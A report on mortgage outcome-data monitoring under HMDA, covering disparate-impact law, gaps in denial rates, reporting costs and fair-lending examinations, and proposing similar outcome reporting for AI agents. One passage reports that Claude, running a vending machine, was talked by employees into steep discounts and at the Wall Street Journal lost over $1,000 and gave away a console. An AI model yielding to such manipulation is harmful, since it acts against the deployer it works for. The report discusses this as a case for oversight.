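# Outcome-data monitoring: what lending reports show regulators, and what reports on AI agents' decisions could show

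## What can a regulator learn from outcomes without seeing how decisions are made?

Outcome-data monitoring means supervising a decision-maker through records of its decisions and their results, without access to the model or rules behind them. Mortgage lending in the United States is one example. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), as amended, most mortgage lenders report who applied for a loan and what became of each application. Bank examiners, researchers, community groups and journalists search those reports for signs of discrimination, which the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibit. Neither law stops a lender from refusing a loan because of credit risk or doubts about repayment, as the Federal Reserve supervisor Julie Stackhouse notes in *Do Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Data Prove Lending Discrimination?* (2018). A lender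 may therefore refuse one group more often than another without breaking either law, so the regulator has to work out why the refusal rates differ.

### From enquiry to decision

Part of the lending process happens before there is anything to report. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the usual sequence. A would-be borrower contacts a lender or a broker who works with several lenders. A loan officer or an online algorithm suggests a type of loan and runs a quick check on the person's credit score and stated income and assets. Someone with a low score or little money for a down payment may decide to stop there, with or without encouragement.

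Applicants who continue submit a formal application with payslips, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer helps with the paperwork but does not make the decision. The lender enters the information into an automated underwriting system, software that recommends for or against approval. The main systems for government-backed loans are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor and the Federal Housing Administration's TOTAL scorecard. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy loans from lenders, while the Federal Housing Administration insures loans. The software uses a statistical model to estimate the risk of default and checks whether the loan meets the programme's rules. It is not allowed to use race or a stand-in for race, such as the applicant's postal code.

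The software's recommendation does not bind the lender. An underwriter in a separate department makes the decision. The underwriter may reject an application that the software passed because the lender cannot confirm the applicant's income, because the appraiser values the house too low, or because the lender has added stricter standards, called overlays, to the programme's own. The underwriter may also approve an application that the software marked down, for instance when the applicant has a good explanation for a problem in the credit history.

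The reported data begin with the application. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) uses more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 to separate four ways an application can end without a loan: the applicant never completes it, the applicant withdraws it, the lender denies it, or the lender approves it and the applicant turns the loan down. HMDA data record all four, and looking only at denials would miss the other three. Black applicants were 41% more likely than white applicants to leave an application incomplete, after adjusting for differences in applicants, loans, lenders and neighbourhoods.

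Since 2018, all but the smaller lenders have also had to report the underwriting software's recommendation and several measures of risk. The reports still leave out people who gave up after the first phone call. They also don't include the lender's overlays or the software's code. Fannie Mae publishes the factors that Desktop Underwriter considers but not the algorithm.

### Two meanings of discrimination

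Bhutta and colleagues write a lender's decision as a function, which makes it easier to say what is missing:

D = h(X, u, w, r) + e

D is the decision whether to deny the application. X stands for the risk factors in the reported data, u for factors that the underwriting software considers but the data omit, w for factors that only the lender considers, r for the applicant's race or ethnicity, and e for human error. A regulator with HMDA data has D, X and, for most applicants, r. It does not have h, the lender's way of turning X, u, w, r and e into D.

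*Disparate treatment* means treating otherwise identical people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. In the notation above, suppose we apply h to a lender's Black applicants twice, once as Black and once as white, with all their risk factors unchanged. If the lender would deny more of them as Black, that is disparate treatment. The definition applies whatever the lender's motive, so it covers both a prejudiced lender and one with no ill will who uses race as a convenient predictor of risk.

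*Disparate impact* is an unjustified unequal effect of a rule that is neutral on its face. For example, a lender might ignore race but rely on a characteristic that correlates with race and that it cannot justify as a business necessity. The idea comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

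By definition, an unequal effect is disparate impact only if it lacks justification. Bhutta and colleagues calculate that if lenders had simply followed the race-blind software in 2018 and 2019, the gap between Black and white denial rates would still have been about 9 percentage points. Whether that gap is disparate impact depends on whether the factors the software uses are justified as predictors of repayment.

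People disagree sharply about whether disparate impact should be unlawful, and the federal government recently changed its position. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that employers will start making decisions by race to avoid liability for unequal results. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule, in effect since July 2026, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for disparate impact. The bureau had already told Congress that it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination when supervising lenders, according to the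 law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Opponents reply that the bureau is discarding half a century of settled law. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, cites a regulation first published in 1977 which recorded that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. Another law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. In employment, disparate-impact liability is written into the statute, so an agency cannot repeal it.

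The dispute affects the legal weight of a gap in outcomes more than how to measure it, and someone has to calculate the gap under either view. A regulator that enforces disparate-impact liability can begin a case with a gap that it can trace to a particular rule. The Office of Legal Counsel would count the gap only to the extent that it supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

### A worked example

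Suppose a lender denies 160 of 2,000 applications from white applicants and 90 of 500 from Black applicants. The denial rates are 8% and 18%, the same as the national rates Bhutta and colleagues report for 2018 and 2019. The *raw gap* is the difference between the groups before the analyst accounts for anything else. It can look large or small depending on how one expresses it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
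|---|---|---|
| Difference in denial rates | 18% − 8% | 10 percentage points |
| Ratio of denial rates, Black to white | 18 ÷ 8 | 2.25 |
| Ratio of approval rates, Black to white | 82 ÷ 92 | 0.89 |

The last figure matters because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment law. Under the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of adverse impact. The rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind; National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives January 2027 as the projected date. It was never a lending rule, but this lender would pass it, since 0.89 is above 0.80. The lender could deny 132 of its 500 Black applicants, 3.3 times the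 white denial rate, and still pass.

The rule is lenient here because most people who apply for a mortgage get one, but it becomes strict where success is rare. An employer that hires 10% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.70, although the gap is only three percentage points and the two rejection rates, 90% and 93%, are nearly the same. So a ratio means little until one knows which outcome it describes. The difference in percentage points is the same size whether one counts approvals or denials, and it converts directly into a number of people. At the white denial rate, this lender would have refused 40 Black applicants, 50 fewer than it did.

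Chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large. If the lender had picked its 250 denials at random from all 2,500 applicants, the two groups' denial rates would typically have differed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Standard significance tests, such as the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, formally compare the gap with what chance would produce. The four-fifths ratio does not account for chance. A tiny lender that denied 4 of 50 white applicants and 2 of 11 Black applicants would have almost the same rates and ratios, but too few applicants to support any conclusion. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that significance tests fix some of the rule's defects but share other limitations with it, and that courts use them to decide whether a practice warrants further scrutiny.

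The example therefore shows that Black applicants fared worse at this lender and that chance is very unlikely to be the reason, but it doesn't show what the reason is.

### Holding recorded factors equal

Now sort the applicants into two bands, strong credit and weak credit. The same totals could come from either of these two lenders:

| Lender | Credit | White applicants: denials | Black applicants: denials |
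|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 72 of 1,800 (4%) | 13 of 325 (4%) |
| A | Weak | 88 of 200 (44%) | 77 of 175 (44%) |
| B | Strong | 72 of 1,800 (4%) | 54 of 450 (12%) |
| B | Weak | 88 of 200 (44%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

Lenders A and B each deny 160 of 2,000 white applicants (8%) and 90 of 500 Black applicants (18%). At lender A, Black and white applicants with the same credit are equally likely to be denied, and the entire gap arises because a larger share of Black applicants have weak credit. At lender B, both groups have the same mix of credit, but Black applicants are denied more often within each credit band. The *residual gap*, the difference in denial rates that remains after the analyst holds recorded factors equal, is zero at A and 10 points at B.

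Regression is the usual way to make this comparison when there are too many factors for a table. It estimates how the chance of denial varies with each recorded factor, and how much more often lenders deny one group than another when those factors are the same. Bhutta and colleagues did this for nearly 9 million applications. They grouped applicants by credit score, loan size relative to home value, and debt payments relative to income. They also accounted for the software's recommendation, the lender, the county and month, the loan amount, the applicant's income, and whether there was a co-applicant. The gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants fell from 9 percentage points (18% versus 8%, both rounded) to about 2. They call the remaining gap "excess denials".

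A residual gap may include effects other than discrimination. If lenders relied on a factor that the data omit, and that factor differs between the groups, its effect becomes part of the residual and can't be distinguished from the effect of race. Lender A's clean result is good evidence against disparate treatment in the decision itself, but it doesn't show whether the lender's measure of credit is fair to use.

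### Three grades of data

An analyst can tell lender A from lender B only with records that link each decision to the applicant's credit. People call several kinds of data "HMDA data", and some of them lack that link.

The least detailed reports give only totals by area or lender, such as the number of applications and denials in a district. The FFIEC (2026), a council of federal financial regulators, publishes such totals in its Aggregate and Disclosure Reports. They are enough to calculate the raw gap between groups, but an analyst who has only totals cannot sort the applications by credit.

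The council's public national file for 2025 covers 4,782 institutions and has one row for each application or loan. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* explains that the public version of lenders' files is modified to protect privacy. The public rows include the debt-to-income ratio, the ratio of the loan to the home's value and the reasons for a denial, but no credit score.

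Regulators and some government researchers hold fuller confidential records, with credit scores, exact dates and the software's recommendations. Bhutta and colleagues worked from these.

Mortgage lenders today file individual rows and other people add them up, so the reporting is not aggregate in the strict sense. The word confuses even readers of specialist work. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) describes the public records as "aggregated at an annual frequency", meaning that the public files, which still have one row per application, give the year of each application but not the date.

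The size of the gap a regulator finds depends heavily on which records it uses. Garcia and Garriga studied more than 30 million public records of home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024 and found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than white applicants with similar recorded finances at the same lender. That is nearly four times the residual gap in the confidential data. The credit scores missing from the public records may not explain the whole difference, because the two samples also cover different years and types of loan.

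### Why the approach appeals for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and takes actions, such as contacting, ranking, refusing or paying people. The company that makes the underlying model (the developer) is often not the organisation that uses the agent to deal with people (the deployer). To examine how the agent makes decisions, a regulator would need access to the model from the developer and to the instructions and surrounding software from the deployer, and would then have to interpret them.

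Mortgage reporting doesn't require regulators to see how a decision was made. Nobody can directly observe an underwriter's reasoning, and Fannie Mae keeps its algorithm private, but lenders file the same report whether the underwriter, the algorithm, or both made the decision. A similar report on an AI agent that screens job applicants or handles refund requests would not require access to the model, and its format would stay the same when the deployer switched models.

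Outcome monitoring would also cover real use, which can differ a good deal from a trial. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. With improved models and better oversight tools, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that rules built around the model as a finished product will probably miss risks that arise where people put agents to work. Sales records from the newspaper's office would have revealed the losses to someone who knew nothing about how Claude works, but a shop's takings are far easier to define and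 record than most of what agents do.

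## What must mortgage lenders report, and at what cost?

Even the mortgage record took more than forty years to reach its present form. Congress and regulators added a few fields at a time, often after a crisis, and each addition let analysts answer a question they couldn't answer before.

### How the record grew

Congress passed HMDA in 1975 to help the public judge whether banks were meeting the housing needs of the places where they operated. It required banks in metropolitan areas to disclose how much they lent in each census tract, a small district used for the national census. NCRC (2026), a coalition of more than 700 community organisations, describes the aim as letting communities identify patterns of disinvestment. A neighbourhood group could use these totals to show that a bank lent heavily on one side of town and very little on the other, but could not tell whether the bank had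 turned residents down or they had never applied.

Under amendments that Congress passed in 1989, lenders had to disclose each application separately, including those that did not lead to a loan, along with the applicant's race, sex and income. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the reporting rules at the time, did not recognise detecting discrimination as one of HMDA's purposes until these amendments, according to the CFPB's *Report on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Rule Voluntary Review* (2023). Analysts could now calculate the raw gap in denial rates and compare Black and white applicants with the same income. But a lender could respond to any such comparison by saying that its Black applicants had worse credit, and the reports contained no data for checking that claim.

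Price reporting came later still, under a 2002 Federal Reserve rule that made lenders report how far the interest rate on a high-priced loan was above a benchmark. Analysts could then see which borrowers were getting the most expensive loans, but not what other borrowers were paying.

After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which put the newly created CFPB in charge of HMDA and required lenders to report more fields, including credit score, age, property value and total fees. The Bureau used its discretion to add the ratio of debt payments to income, the ratio of debt on the home to its value, the interest rate, and the underwriting software's recommendation. It also required lenders to report their reasons for denials, which had been optional. Lenders first reported most of this information in their 2018 data. Regulators could then compare denial rates among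 applicants with similar credit, as in the example of lenders A and B, and check whether a lender overrode the software more often for one group than for another.

The number of entries in each row grew from 35 to 110, partly because a single fact can take up many entries. Race takes 18, to allow for several answers from two applicants.

| Field | Reported since | Who can see it | Can smaller banks leave it out? |
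|---|---|---|---|
| Census tract | 1975, as totals | Public | No |
| Race, sex and income | 1989 amendments | Public | No |
| Outcome of the application | 1989 amendments | Public | No |
| Reasons for denial | 2018 (optional before) | Public | Mostly |
| Interest rate and fees | 2018 | Public | Yes |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 2018 | Public | Yes |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 2018 | Public | Yes |
| Credit score | 2018 | Regulators only | Yes |
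| Software's recommendation | 2018 | Regulators only | Yes |

A single field, the reason for denial, can show that income has become a bigger obstacle and for which applicants, which a denial rate alone would not reveal. In 2022, lenders cited insufficient income in more than half of denials of Asian applicants, about 45% of denials for both Black and Hispanic applicants, and about 40% of denials of white applicants. All four figures had been below 40% in 2018, the CFPB found.

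### What the public cannot see

The public rows don't include borrowers' names, but land records usually show who took out a mortgage, from which lender and for how much. Someone could use those records to match a row to a household and learn its income and debts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) notes the concern that people could identify borrowers by combining HMDA data with other public records.

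The Dodd-Frank Act told the CFPB to modify the public rows to protect privacy. The Bureau read this as a balancing test, so it alters or withholds a field if publishing it would create a privacy risk that the public benefit does not justify. Only regulators see exact dates and credit scores. Exact dates would make it easier to match a row to a borrower, and anyone who did so would learn something sensitive from the credit score. The Bureau set out its choices in guidance in December 2018. It later planned a formal rule on public disclosure but dropped the plan in 2021, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB releases voluntary report on October 2015 and subsequent HMDA rule amendments* (2023).

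### Who has to report

A bank or credit union must report its ordinary mortgages if it made at least 25 of them in each of the two preceding years and meets several other conditions, including having an office in a metropolitan area. A bank with only rural branches is therefore exempt however much it lends. The lender's assets must also exceed a threshold that the CFPB adjusts for inflation and set at $59 million for 2026. Mortgage companies that are not banks must meet the 25-loan and metropolitan tests but not the asset test. A separate threshold of 200 a year applies to home-equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow repeatedly against their homes. The CFPB estimates that the data covered between 93% and 97% of first mortgages made from 2015 to 2019, and about 80% of home-equity lines from 2018 to 2020.

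In 2018 Congress excused banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year from reporting most of the newer data fields, unless they have a poor record of serving their communities. About 2,050 institutions had this partial exemption that year, while about 3,650 reported in full. Some exempt lenders still have to give reasons for denial because their supervisor requires it. Reports from exempt lenders show race, income and the outcome but no measure of credit, as all lenders' reports did in the 1990s, so a regulator that wants to learn more has to ask the lender for its files.

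The 25-loan threshold is in dispute. The Bureau raised it to 100 in 2020, NCRC and others sued, and in 2022 a federal court struck down the increase. NCRC calculates that a threshold of 50 loans would exempt 25% of the lenders that reported in 2024, a threshold of 100 would exempt 30%, and a threshold of 200 would exempt almost half.

The share of loans that would go unreported is much smaller. About 4,800 lenders filed reports for 2025. If 30% of them stopped, and each made fewer than 100 loans, the data would lose at most 144,000 loans a year, while lenders take several million applications. Bank trade groups told the CFPB that this loss was limited and that occasional studies of particular regions could fill the gap more cheaply. Consumer and civil-rights groups replied that the loss would fall unevenly. By their count, a threshold of 100 loans would remove more than a tenth of reported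 applications in about 5% of counties, and nearly 60% of those counties are rural.

Both sides have a point, because the damage depends on what the analyst wants to know. A lender that makes 50 loans a year has too few applicants for a reliable comparison of its own denial rates, but its records still help show whether Black residents of a rural county can get a mortgage from any lender.

The Trump administration wants to lighten the reporting. A March 2026 executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, directs the CFPB to consider raising the asset limit for smaller banks, excluding inquiries from the reports, protecting privacy, and cutting the cost of software and training. Consumer Finance Monitor questions whether the CFPB can change the asset limit by regulation, and says lenders already do not report inquiries, apart from some formal requests for pre-approval.

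The order does not itself change any rule, and the Bureau appears to have proposed no change to HMDA by early December 2026. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists no HMDA item in its summary of the rulemaking agenda that the Bureau released in July, but the Bureau drew up that agenda in January, before the order. The Bureau also asked for comments on mortgage disclosures in July, but Wolak (2026), in *CFPB seeks input on mortgage disclosures and TRID rules*, describes a request about paperwork other than HMDA reports, such as reverse mortgage disclosures.

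### What reporting costs

For its 2023 review, the CFPB estimated the ongoing cost of reporting for three typical lenders that differ in the complexity of their operations, which generally increases with size. The estimates are in 2018 dollars and cover ordinary mortgages.

| Lender's complexity | Applications a year | Cost per application under the old rule | Added by the 2018 requirements | Total per application |
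|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | $50 | $42 | $92 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | $33 | $11 | $45 |
| High | 50,000 | $6.50 | $0.47 | $7 |

The figures of $0.47, $11 and $42 per application are only the added cost of compliance, but NCRC presents them as the whole cost in its comment to the Bureau. For the smallest lender, the added cost is less than half of the whole cost.

Small lenders pay more per application because much of the work, such as training staff, is the same however many applications come in. They also do more of the work by hand. Their total cost is still lower, with the smallest lender in the table spending about $4,600 a year and the largest about $350,000. The Bureau's estimates for all lenders and types of loan add up to roughly $193 million for 2018, including $67 million for the new requirements.

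According to the same estimates, full reporting would have cost the 2,050 partially exempt institutions about $22.5 million in 2018, while partial reporting cost them $14.5 million. The exemption therefore saved about $3,900 per institution, but regulators lost the credit scores, debt ratios and software recommendations for all of those institutions' applicants.

Lenders describe higher costs. In a 2019 survey by bank trade associations, nearly two thirds of respondents had bought new software for the 2018 requirements, at an average cost of $412,874. Almost half were paying for reporting software every year, at an average of $88,281. These averages are far higher than $4,600 a year, but a few very large purchases can raise an average, so they are a poor guide to what a small bank pays. The lowest-volume lender that the Bureau interviewed put its cost at $125 per application, including almost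 $90 for outside auditors, which is above the Bureau's estimate but not drastically so.

The industry also complains that reporting changes how banks lend. Trade groups told the Bureau that lenders near the threshold limit their lending to stay below it. One large institution argued that the rules push community banks towards standardised loans that do not suit every borrower. The Bureau said it knew of no evidence that the 2018 requirements had driven lenders out of the market. But it conceded that it had no comparison group of lenders unaffected by the rule, so its review cannot show whether the rule had smaller effects on lending.

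NCRC thinks even the official figures are too high. In 2026 the CFPB estimated that reporting takes about 1.5 million hours a year in total, or a little over 300 hours per reporting lender. NCRC objects that lenders need most of this data anyway to underwrite and sell a loan, and that software now transfers it into the report. This is a good argument about the work of collecting the data but a weaker one about checking it, since someone still has to decide which applications count and correct the errors. Reporting also saves lenders some time later because, according to the CFPB, examiners can now take most of the data they need from the HMDA file.

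### Small-business lending starts with less

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act also called for a similar record of lending to small businesses. The CFPB issued a first rule in 2023, but banks challenged it in court and the Bureau repeatedly postponed the deadlines. The Bureau published a much narrower version on May 1, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026) compares the two rules.

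The 2023 rule covered lenders that made at least 100 small-business loans a year. The new rule raises that threshold to 1,000, which exempts as many as 1,570 banks and credit unions. Because a few big lenders make most of the loans, the Bureau expects the share of bank and credit-union loans in the data to fall only from about 94–95% to 92–93%. The Bureau also excluded farm loans and merchant cash advances, in which a business receives a lump sum in return for a share of its future sales, and lowered the annual revenue limit for a small business from $5 million to $1 million.

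The missing fields will hamper analysts more than the missing lenders will. The Bureau dropped all pricing information, so two $50,000 loans to bakeries, one at 8% and the other at 14%, may look the same in the data. A lender that approves everyone but charges some groups more will appear to treat them equally.

The Bureau also dropped the reasons for denial. Rejected applicants can still obtain them under an older rule, so the lender has them on record, but an analyst comparing lenders will not be able to tell a refusal over poor credit from one over weak revenue. Neither version of the rule required lenders to report credit scores. An analyst can control for the business's revenue, age, industry and requested amount, but any remaining gap will include the effects of differences in credit history.

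Some of the remaining requirements improve on those for mortgages. Lenders must report both the amount the business applied for and the amount they approved, which will show whether some groups are offered less than they ask for. They must also, where feasible, keep data on the owners' race and sex away from the staff who make the decisions, which HMDA does not require.

The Bureau bases its case for starting small on HMDA's history. The mortgage record began with a few facts and grew over decades, and it did not include prices for more than twenty years. The Bureau argues that in 2023 it overestimated the value of the extra fields and underestimated how hard they would be to collect, especially in a system's first years. It plans to begin with core lenders, products and data, and to add more later.

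Lenders are more likely to report a short list accurately, and a rule will produce more data if it survives in court. But HMDA's history also shows the risk of starting slowly. When subprime lending to borrowers with weak credit took off, the mortgage reports held very little about prices. According to the CFPB, policymakers later concluded that communities had lacked the information to understand the risks they faced. Later additions to the reports could not recover the prices of earlier loans.

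Lenders must start collecting the small-business data on January 1, 2028, and file their first reports by June 1, 2029, nearly nineteen years after Congress asked for them. The Bureau will study a full year of reports before deciding what to make public.

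## How does a suspicious pattern become a case against a lender?

Examiners need a lender's own files to find out what caused a gap in the reported data, but they can't read every file at every lender. They therefore start with quick comparisons across many lenders and end by reviewing individual applications at one of them. The steps below come from the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that five federal agencies share for examining banks and credit unions.

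### From the screen to the loan files

The screen relies mainly on HMDA data. Examiners compare denial rates by race, national origin and sex, preferably within income bands. They also check whether one group waits longer for a decision, pays more, or withdraws or abandons more applications. Interviews and policy documents provide other warning signs, such as vague lending standards, frequent exceptions to them, and loan officers whose pay depends on how many loans they make.

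Examiners then choose a "focal point", the manual's term for one combination of loan type, market, decision centre, period and pair of groups. One example is refinancing applications from Hispanic and white applicants that a bank's Phoenix office decided in 2025. Examiners give priority to focal points with several or severe warning signs, reliable data, many loans and weak internal controls. If a centre has denied fewer than five minority applicants, they normally leave race out of their review of its denials and examine something else, such as prices. They can make an exception for a stark pattern, such as a lender approving almost all of 100 white applicants and none of four Black ones.

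Examiners also check a sample of the reported data against the loan files, and if they find serious errors, they may have to wait for the lender to correct them. Bad data used to be a common problem. GAO's *Fair Lending* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, found that examiners at four agencies said poor HMDA data made discrimination harder to detect. No agency fined a lender for inaccurate reports until fiscal year 1994.

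The examiners next request files, usually from the past year, on minority applicants the lender denied and white applicants it approved. They concentrate on borderline cases, because a lender is likely to approve an excellent applicant and refuse a very weak one whatever their race. The outcome for a borderline applicant depends more on the loan officer's judgement and help.

The manual illustrates this with two couples who apply for car loans. The lender finds a court judgment on the non-minority couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that the court had cancelled it, and makes the loan. The lender also finds negative information on the minority couple's report, but turns them down without asking about it. If these had been mortgage applications, the HMDA reports would have shown one approval and one denial for poor credit, but not that the lender had helped only one couple.

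### Comparing applicants at one lender

At a lender with many applications, examiners can use regression to estimate the gap among similar applicants. The model has to reflect that lender's own rules, since banks may differ on whether to refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy. The Consumer Mortgage Coalition's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (2006), testimony to Congress from a lenders' trade group, criticizes advocacy groups' studies for typically assuming that all lenders follow the same guidelines. The objection is fair for studies that pool many lenders, but it doesn't apply to a model that examiners build from one lender's files.

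The OCC, which supervises national banks, uses regression in selected examinations. Federal Reserve examiners can get extra analyses from the Board's staff, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised FFIEC Fair Lending Examination Procedures and Use of Specialized Examination Techniques* (2009).

Examiners can also compare files by hand. Suppose a lender denied three Black applicants because their debt payments would have taken 44%, 46% and 51% of their income. The applicant at 44% came closest to qualifying, so examiners use that applicant as the benchmark and look for approved white applicants at 44% or higher. If the lender approved white applicants at 45% and 47%, both approvals are "overlaps" that it must explain. If it approved no white applicant above 43%, there are no overlaps.

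Before comparing applicants, examiners have to correct for any help the lender gave some but not others. In another of the manual's examples, a lender counts a white applicant's overtime pay, which lowers the debt ratio to 42%, and approves the loan. It ignores a minority applicant's overtime and denies the loan at a ratio of 46%. Counting the overtime would have lowered that ratio to 41%, so the examiners use 41%. A regression based on the lender's ratios would have treated the white applicant as the better risk.

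A few overlaps may not amount to a pattern. If the evidence is suggestive but insufficient, examiners enlarge the sample.

### The lender's reply and referral

Examiners then ask the lender's management to explain the overlaps and any statistically significant differences in prices. The manual lists common explanations and ways to test them.

A lender may say that it approved a white applicant because he was a long-standing customer. Examiners then check whether it treated long-standing Black customers the same way. They can accept opposite decisions on two applicants with different strengths and weaknesses, but not on two identical ones. A lender that cites a "gut feeling" must support it with a specific fact. A lender that blames random inconsistency must identify Black applicants who benefited from it and white applicants who lost out.

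Examiners are also not supposed to come up with reasons for a denial on the lender's behalf. A credit problem they notice in a denied applicant's file counts only if the lender based its decision on that problem at the time.

If the lender's explanations don't satisfy the agency, it considers acting itself and referring the case. It must refer the lender to the Justice Department if it has "reason to believe" the lender engaged in a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, which covers repeated, regular or institutionalised conduct. GAO found in 1996 that some officials and examiners were unsure what these phrases meant, so similar evidence might have led to a referral at one agency but not at another.

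Regulators flag far more lenders than end up in court. The Federal Reserve identified about 200 lenders with potentially problematic disparities in the 2004 data, according to the Consumer Mortgage Coalition. Regulators asked them for detailed explanations, and the examinations were still under way when the coalition testified in June 2006. GAO counted ten lawsuits that the Justice Department had filed against lenders between 1992 and August 1996, most of which were settled before trial. The first major one, against Decatur Federal Savings and Loan in Atlanta, followed an investigation that began in 1989.

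The two counts are from different decades, so they don't give the share of flagged lenders that regulators refer or sue. A screen can also have effects besides lawsuits. The coalition expected even lenders that examiners cleared to change their practices to avoid the cost of another investigation.

### False alarms and missed cases

Regulators need the later stages because a screen that covers thousands of lenders will flag many of them by chance. Suppose 5,000 lenders all treat applicants fairly, and a regulator makes eight comparisons at each, say denials and prices for four groups. The regulator flags a gap if chance would produce one that large only 2.5% of the time. That threshold is about two standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a gap due to chance alone. The 40,000 comparisons produce about 1,000 flags. If the comparisons are independent, those flags fall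 on roughly 900 different fair lenders.

If another 250 lenders do discriminate, each in one of the eight comparisons, and the screen catches half of them, about 125 of the regulator's more than 1,100 flags will be correct, or roughly one in nine. That rate may be high enough for choosing which lenders to examine, but it is far too low to justify accusing any of them.

The regulator could set a higher threshold. It would have to ignore any gap smaller than about four standard errors to get only one false alarm in 40,000 comparisons. Or it could flag a lender only if the same gap appeared two years running, which would happen by chance in about 25 of the 40,000 comparisons.

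Neither remedy helps when the data omit a factor that explains the gap. Lender A in the earlier example treated equally creditworthy applicants alike, but its raw gap was more than six standard errors wide and would probably recur every year. A screen that used only raw denial rates would keep flagging it.

Small lenders present the opposite problem. Consider one that denies 7 of 40 Black applicants (about 18%) and 32 of 400 white applicants (8%). These are almost the same rates as at lender A, which had 2,500 applicants, but with so few Black applicants the result depends on the test:

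| Test | Result | Flag at the 2.5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from each group's own denial rate | Gap of 1.5 standard errors | No |
| Standard error from one denial rate for both groups | Gap of 2.0 standard errors | Yes, barely |
| Fisher's exact test | 5% probability of so large a gap by chance | No |

Fisher's test is the most suitable for small numbers because it doesn't rely on the approximation that the other two use. But even if this lender's true denial rates were 18% and 8% every year, the test would flag the lender in fewer than half of those years.

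Pooling four years of similar results would double the gap in standard errors and make it hard to dismiss. But the lender may have changed its standards during those years, and the analyst would then be comparing people who faced different rules. The manual's minimum of five denials also protects small lenders from scrutiny. At a denial rate of 18%, a centre needs about 28 Black applicants a year before examiners would normally look for racial discrimination in its denials.

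### What courts make of HMDA statistics

Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for an examination, but they start with the public data. In 2022, Bloomberg used those data to report that Wells Fargo approved a smaller share of refinancing applications from Black applicants than from white ones. Plaintiffs then sued the bank in federal court in California, alleging that it discriminated against minority applicants, and sought to represent all of those applicants in a class action.

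The court refused to certify the class on August 5, 2025. According to *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025), the court found that the case focused on the gap in denial rates but lacked classwide evidence that Wells Fargo had caused the gap. The decision did not clear Wells Fargo of discrimination. A class action needs evidence that can settle an important question for all members at once, and the bank may have refused different applicants for different reasons.

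Chernin and colleagues argue more generally that HMDA statistics can't establish discrimination without a review of loan files. They work at Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that provides expert analysis for lawsuits. The Consumer Mortgage Coalition openly represents lenders, while Chernin and colleagues don't say in their article whether their clients are lenders. A lender's lawyers would still welcome their argument.

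The evidence comes from ten large lenders, picked at random from the 168 with at least 10,000 records in the 2024 data. At all ten, Black applicants were more likely than white applicants to have debt payments of at least half their income. Taking debt into account made the most difference at the lender where this disparity was largest. A ranking of lenders by raw gap would therefore partly reflect who applied to each.

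The authors also emphasise that the public data never explained more than 56% of the variation in a lender's decisions. This is weaker evidence against the measured racial gap than it sounds, because a model can predict individual decisions badly and still measure the gap correctly, as long as the missing factors don't differ between the groups. Random mistakes by underwriters, for example, would lower the percentage without distorting the gap.

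Chernin and colleagues describe statistics as the first step of an examination and say that examiners must review files before concluding that a lender discriminated. Under the FDIC manual, however, an agency may use its own statistical procedures instead of the standard comparison of files when a lender uses credit scoring or makes many home loans. Statistics can therefore be a large part of the evidence if the analyst has the lender's own data and knows its rules.

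### The law since July 2026

Even a well-measured gap has had less legal force since July 21, 2026, when the CFPB's rule ending disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect. The Bureau reasoned that its regulation must match the words of the statute, and that this outweighs people's reliance on the old interpretation.

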